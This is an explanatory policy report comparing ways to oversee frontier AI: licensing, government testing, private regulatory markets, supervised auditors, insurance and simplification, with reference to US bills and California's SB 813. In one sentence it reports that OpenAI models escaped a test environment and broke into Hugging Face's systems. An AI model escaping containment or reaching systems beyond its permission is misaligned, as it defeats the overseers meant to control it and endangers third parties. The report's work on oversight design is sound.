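| Supervised auditors | A supervisory body, with government approval | Private auditors | The company | The auditor reports the failure; a careless auditor loses its accreditation | Nobody checks the auditors |
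| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | The insurer | The company, through premiums and damages | Higher premiums, no cover, or a lost lawsuit | Developers don't bear the full cost of harm |
| Simplification | The provider, or existing product law | Mostly the provider | The provider | Authorities act after sale, and victims sue | Compliance costs too much for what it achieves |

Legislators can combine these designs, and most of the bills before the US Congress do.

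### Approval before release

A company can't normally sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it for a particular use. The manufacturer runs the clinical trials and pays a fee of more than $4 million, and the agency's scientists examine the data. Nuclear regulators license a power plant before it operates and keep inspecting it afterwards.

An AI licensing agency would require public officials to decide how much risk is too much, a question that Article 9 and the state laws leave open. It would also shift the burden of proof from the authority, which at present generally has to show that a system breaks the law, to the licence applicant, who would have to show that its system is safe enough.

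Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something close to this in a June 2026 essay, which the California State Assembly analysis of SB 813 quotes at length. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Qualified third parties would test every model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, the authorities would block or reverse its release.

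The FAA's record is a warning about delegating safety checks to the company being regulated. The agency had too few specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019. Passengers had assumed that a public agency had checked the software, but Boeing had done much of the checking itself.

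Licensing might also be too slow for AI. The US nuclear regulator took about six years to certify NuScale's small reactor, by which time an AI model would be several generations out of date. Licensing can be faster. The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the companies applied. But it knew what to look for in the trial data, and there is no equivalent trial for loss of control. An AI agency might have to choose between refusing every model and approving some on weak evidence.

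Two bills would introduce licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare with rival bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would do the testing. The Ban Superintelligence Act would require permission even to work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would get complete access to laboratories' data centres, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The department's secretary could redefine "advanced" as the technology changed, which would keep the threshold current but give one official great power over an industry.

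The stage at which a company needs permission matters as much as the test. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

### Public bodies that do the testing themselves

NIST already runs a public testing programme for face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they haven't seen. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), it reported results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers. For many of the algorithms, the rate of false matches differed between ethnic groups, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Developers didn't choose the test or pay for it, and a police force could compare products on the same scale. However, participation was voluntary, and NIST couldn't take a bad product off the market.

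The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of the developer's research, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

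Such a body needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. An earlier bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes this as an order of magnitude more than the current $15 million, though it is just under seven times as much. Even well-paid evaluators might hope for a job at the company where they have spent two years.

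Government testers also face political pressure. The White House has already told NIST which subjects to remove from its risk framework. A government that wants its country's companies to stay ahead of China's might press its own laboratory to pass their models. The public would probably trust an official pass more than a private one. Publishing the test results, along with what the testers couldn't examine, would make such interference harder to hide.

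### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The government would then check the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence.

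For medical chatbots, the government might set a maximum number of wrong doses per million conversations. One private regulator could monitor live conversations, while another tested each new version before release. If both kept their clients within the limit, the cheaper regulator would win more clients. If the second regulator's clients kept exceeding the limit, the government would suspend that regulator's licence. The regulators would choose their own testing methods and could change them quickly, so officials would never have to write one.

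This depends on the government being able to observe the result. It can count wrong doses, but catastrophes are too rare to show which regulator is lax. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. The probability that five years pass without a disaster is:

- strict regulator: 0.995^5 = 97.5%
- lax regulator: 0.98^5 = 90.4%

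A strict assessment body and a lax one would both most likely have a perfect record, and the lax one would probably be cheaper. Something similar happened with credit rating agencies. American regulators recognised a small group of agencies, and the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agency that rated those securities. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

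The Great American AI Act included part of the idea. CAISI would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to hire at least one. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Act's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would divide developers by size. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a large developer would need a competent third party to confirm that the developer follows its chosen framework. A very large one would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. In the July version, "very large" means revenue above $5 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill.

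Judging adequacy goes well beyond the Illinois audit, and would catch a developer that promises only "appropriate measures". But the revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so the IVO would have to decide what is adequate without the public target that Hadfield and Clark's design relies on. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the earlier draft would also have shielded IVOs from liability. Without a public target or the risk of lawsuits, a private regulator would have little reason to be strict with the company paying it.

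The licensing official could be a weak point too. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary could appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which other under secretaries of commerce need. It attributes the difference to a drafting quirk. If so, Congress could easily correct it.

### How SB 813 changed on its way into law

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025, and Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored it. The bill originally proposed a regulatory market with a reward for taking part, but little of the reward remained in the version the governor signed.

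| Version | Who would set the standards | What a company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" | A presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care |
| January 2026 | IVOs, with a state commission reviewing their work | A certificate |
| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission | A finding that it met a minimum or an advanced standard |
| As signed, September 2026 | IVOs, which propose their methods when they apply | Evidence that a court may consider |

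The presumption that the developer of a certified model had been careful was meant to persuade companies to volunteer for certification. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes how it could have protected the developer in a lawsuit. Someone injured by a certified chatbot could still have won, but would have had to overcome the presumption. Private bodies would have issued the certificates, and critics worried that these bodies could become too close to the industry.

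A California Senate analysis from January 2026 lists opponents with quite different interests, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California. Lawyers who represent injured people had an obvious reason to dislike the presumption, but the analysis no longer includes it when describing the bill. A cost estimate apparently left over from the earlier version still mentions it. The analysis doesn't explain the change. The industry group TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", which was a fair criticism of the bill without the presumption.

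The commission was meant to keep the standards current without new legislation, which one supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, praises in the Assembly analysis of July 2026. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission had to follow the usual procedures for regulations, such as public comment and court review.

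McNerney accepted several amendments. Encode, an AI safety group, wanted the legislature to share the governor's power of appointment, so one amendment let the leaders of each house fill one seat. Another made an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. That provision is the only part of the original legal protection left in the final law.

The final version of the law drops the commission and instead requires a state agency to convene working groups. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Chamber's objections are a plausible reason for the change, but the July analysis predates it and so cannot confirm this. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0.

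The compromise removed most of the demand for the service the law creates. Legislators could have restored it by requiring audits, but according to the Assembly analysis, SB 53 and three other California AI bills all had their audit requirements removed. Industry groups argued in a letter that an AI auditing profession hardly existed. That was a reasonable objection to an immediate mandate, but firms are unlikely to train auditors if no one is required to hire them.

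### A supervisor for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping private auditors and creating a body to supervise them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. The PCAOB registers accounting firms, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or ban them. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it, so no single company can cut off its funding.

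The AI version would be a non-profit. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialities, so a firm might qualify to audit a developer's cybersecurity but not its tests for biological weapons. AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists would also fund separate public assessments of audit quality.

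The PCAOB's history partly supports the idea. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The board picks some audits because they are risky, so the share for all audits may be lower. Without inspections, though, investors would have known of few of these deficiencies. The board has also had a problem with capture. Employees who left it for the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used them to improve the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

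An accounting inspector also has accounting rules to apply. An AI inspector could confirm that an auditor had read the incident records, but two inspectors might disagree about whether a test for hidden misalignment was adequate. The supervisor would therefore have to develop standards while enforcing them, and it would compete with auditors and developers for the same experts.

Another proposal would protect people who test AI systems in good faith. A researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot may break its terms of service, and the company could close the researcher's account or sue. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for such work, provided the tester follows established good practice. The condition matters because an auditor who carelessly leaks a model should still be held responsible.

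These proposals would also use government purchasing to create demand for audits. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model whose developer had not passed an audit, and defence ministries could set especially strict conditions. Purchasing rules need little new legislation, but they affect only companies that want government contracts, and a ministry in a hurry may grant exceptions.

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. No federal body yet licenses or inspects such auditors, so developers may hire them before any supervision is in place. Until it is, the auditors' quality will depend mostly on the developers' choices.

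### Liability and insurers as assessors

If developers had to pay for all the harm their systems caused, they and their insurers would have a reason to find risks that no regulator had thought of. An insurer could examine a model before agreeing to a policy, charge less for better safeguards, and raise the price after an incident. This worked for steam boilers. From 1866, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, insured boilers and sent engineers to inspect them, because every explosion it prevented saved it money.

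Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs were dangerous, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, and no policy would cover the whole loss. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer is insured for $1 billion, the expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. The premium would therefore reflect about 1% of the risk. The developer would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for the rest of the damage.

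The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy: awarding extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. A developer would then pay for some of the danger while it still had the money to do so. Courts would still face the difficulty of estimating rare events, because they would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe.

Some insurers would prefer to exclude AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require developers that sell to them to carry explicit cover for AI risks. Their contributors include people from an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, and from Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, so some of them have an interest in the market they propose. Insurance still seems promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives customers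 wrong prices, because insurers will soon have claims data on them.

Congress is considering stricter liability, the opposite of what SB 813 first offered. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a legal duty of care. Neither approach would do much for rejected job applicants, who usually have no way to discover the harm.

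### Asking less of providers

The proposals so far all add an institution or a duty, but Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU's AI Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus didn't fix this because it mainly postponed the deadlines. The requirements won't necessarily be cheaper in December 2027 for a company that can't afford them in 2026.

The Act's classes also provide evidence for simplification, because they don't depend on measured risk. A provider of software used for a café's job advertisement can have the same duties as a provider of software that screens thousands of applicants. But this mismatch could justify adding duties for dangerous systems as well as removing them for harmless ones.

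Legislators could leave AI in products to product law, as the Omnibus did for machinery. In December 2025 the Commission proposed similar treatment for medical devices in a separate revision of the device rules, but Parliament and the Council kept them under the Act's direct requirements when they adopted the Omnibus. Moving them to the device rules would reduce notified bodies' work during the backlog, but patients would be protected only if those rules gained equivalent checks on training data and bias.

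Simplification is harder to defend for recruitment or credit scoring, where no product law would apply instead. Requiring fewer documents would save money, and some of the current ones probably do little except reassure managers. But market surveillance authorities rely on these documents when they investigate. If providers documented less before sale, authorities would need to test more systems afterwards, and many member states have barely set up their authorities. A simpler regime could reasonably drop duplicate paperwork and keep the test results, particularly error rates for different groups.

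### Four ways the designs can fail

| Design | Capture by industry | Shortage of expertise | Slow updating | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Large companies favour tests that start-ups can't afford | The agency relies on the applicant's staff | Reviews may outlast the model | An official approval looks like proof of safety |
| Public testing body | Testers hope for industry jobs; politicians interfere | Government pay is low | Staff can change tests without a new law | A pass may cover only the risks that the body can measure |
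| Regulatory market | Companies choose the most lenient regulator | Regulators can pay more, but hire from the same small group | Methods can change quickly | A clean record means little when disasters are rare |
| Supervised auditors | Staff move between auditors and supervisor | Both need experts | Standards wait for government approval | Inspections expose some bad audits |
| Liability and insurance | Insurers depend on a few large clients | Insurers lack claims data | Premiums can change yearly | Cover stops at the policy limit |
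| Simplification | Companies lobby for exemptions | Fewer assessors are needed | There are fewer rules to update | Less paperwork, but also fewer faults discovered |

None of the proposals would increase the supply of experts, so their feasibility depends heavily on how many systems need to be assessed. A licensing agency or public laboratory for frontier models would deal with only a handful of companies and could plausibly hire enough people. The same agency could not approve every recruitment tool in Europe. For those tools, random public tests after sale would probably achieve more for the money than licensing each product.

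The designs also fail at different times. Licensing fails before release, when lax standards let an unsafe system through, while liability takes effect only after someone has been hurt. Compensation is a poor substitute for stopping the release of a model that might help to make a biological weapon, but requiring approval before release would be excessive for a chatbot that misquotes prices.

### What Congress may adopt

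Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

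The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will have a Democratic majority. Some in the industry also want a federal law. OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported when California enacted its audit laws.

Supporters of a slower approach would wait for the evidence that laws such as SB 53 produce. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while acting too late leaves the public exposed to serious harm. Waiting is easier to accept if later legislation can take effect quickly. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027.

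The bills also differ in their effect on state laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years and made the main duties of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws federal. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in force.

Overriding state law could leave a gap in oversight until a federal replacement is working. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this in its criticism of a proposed federal framework that depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. Congress can cancel a state law quickly, but training and licensing assessors takes years. If Congress cancelled the Illinois audit requirement in 2027 and the first federal assessors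 were ready in 2030, the largest developers would have no compulsory outside audit for two years after the state requirement was due to start in 2028. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.
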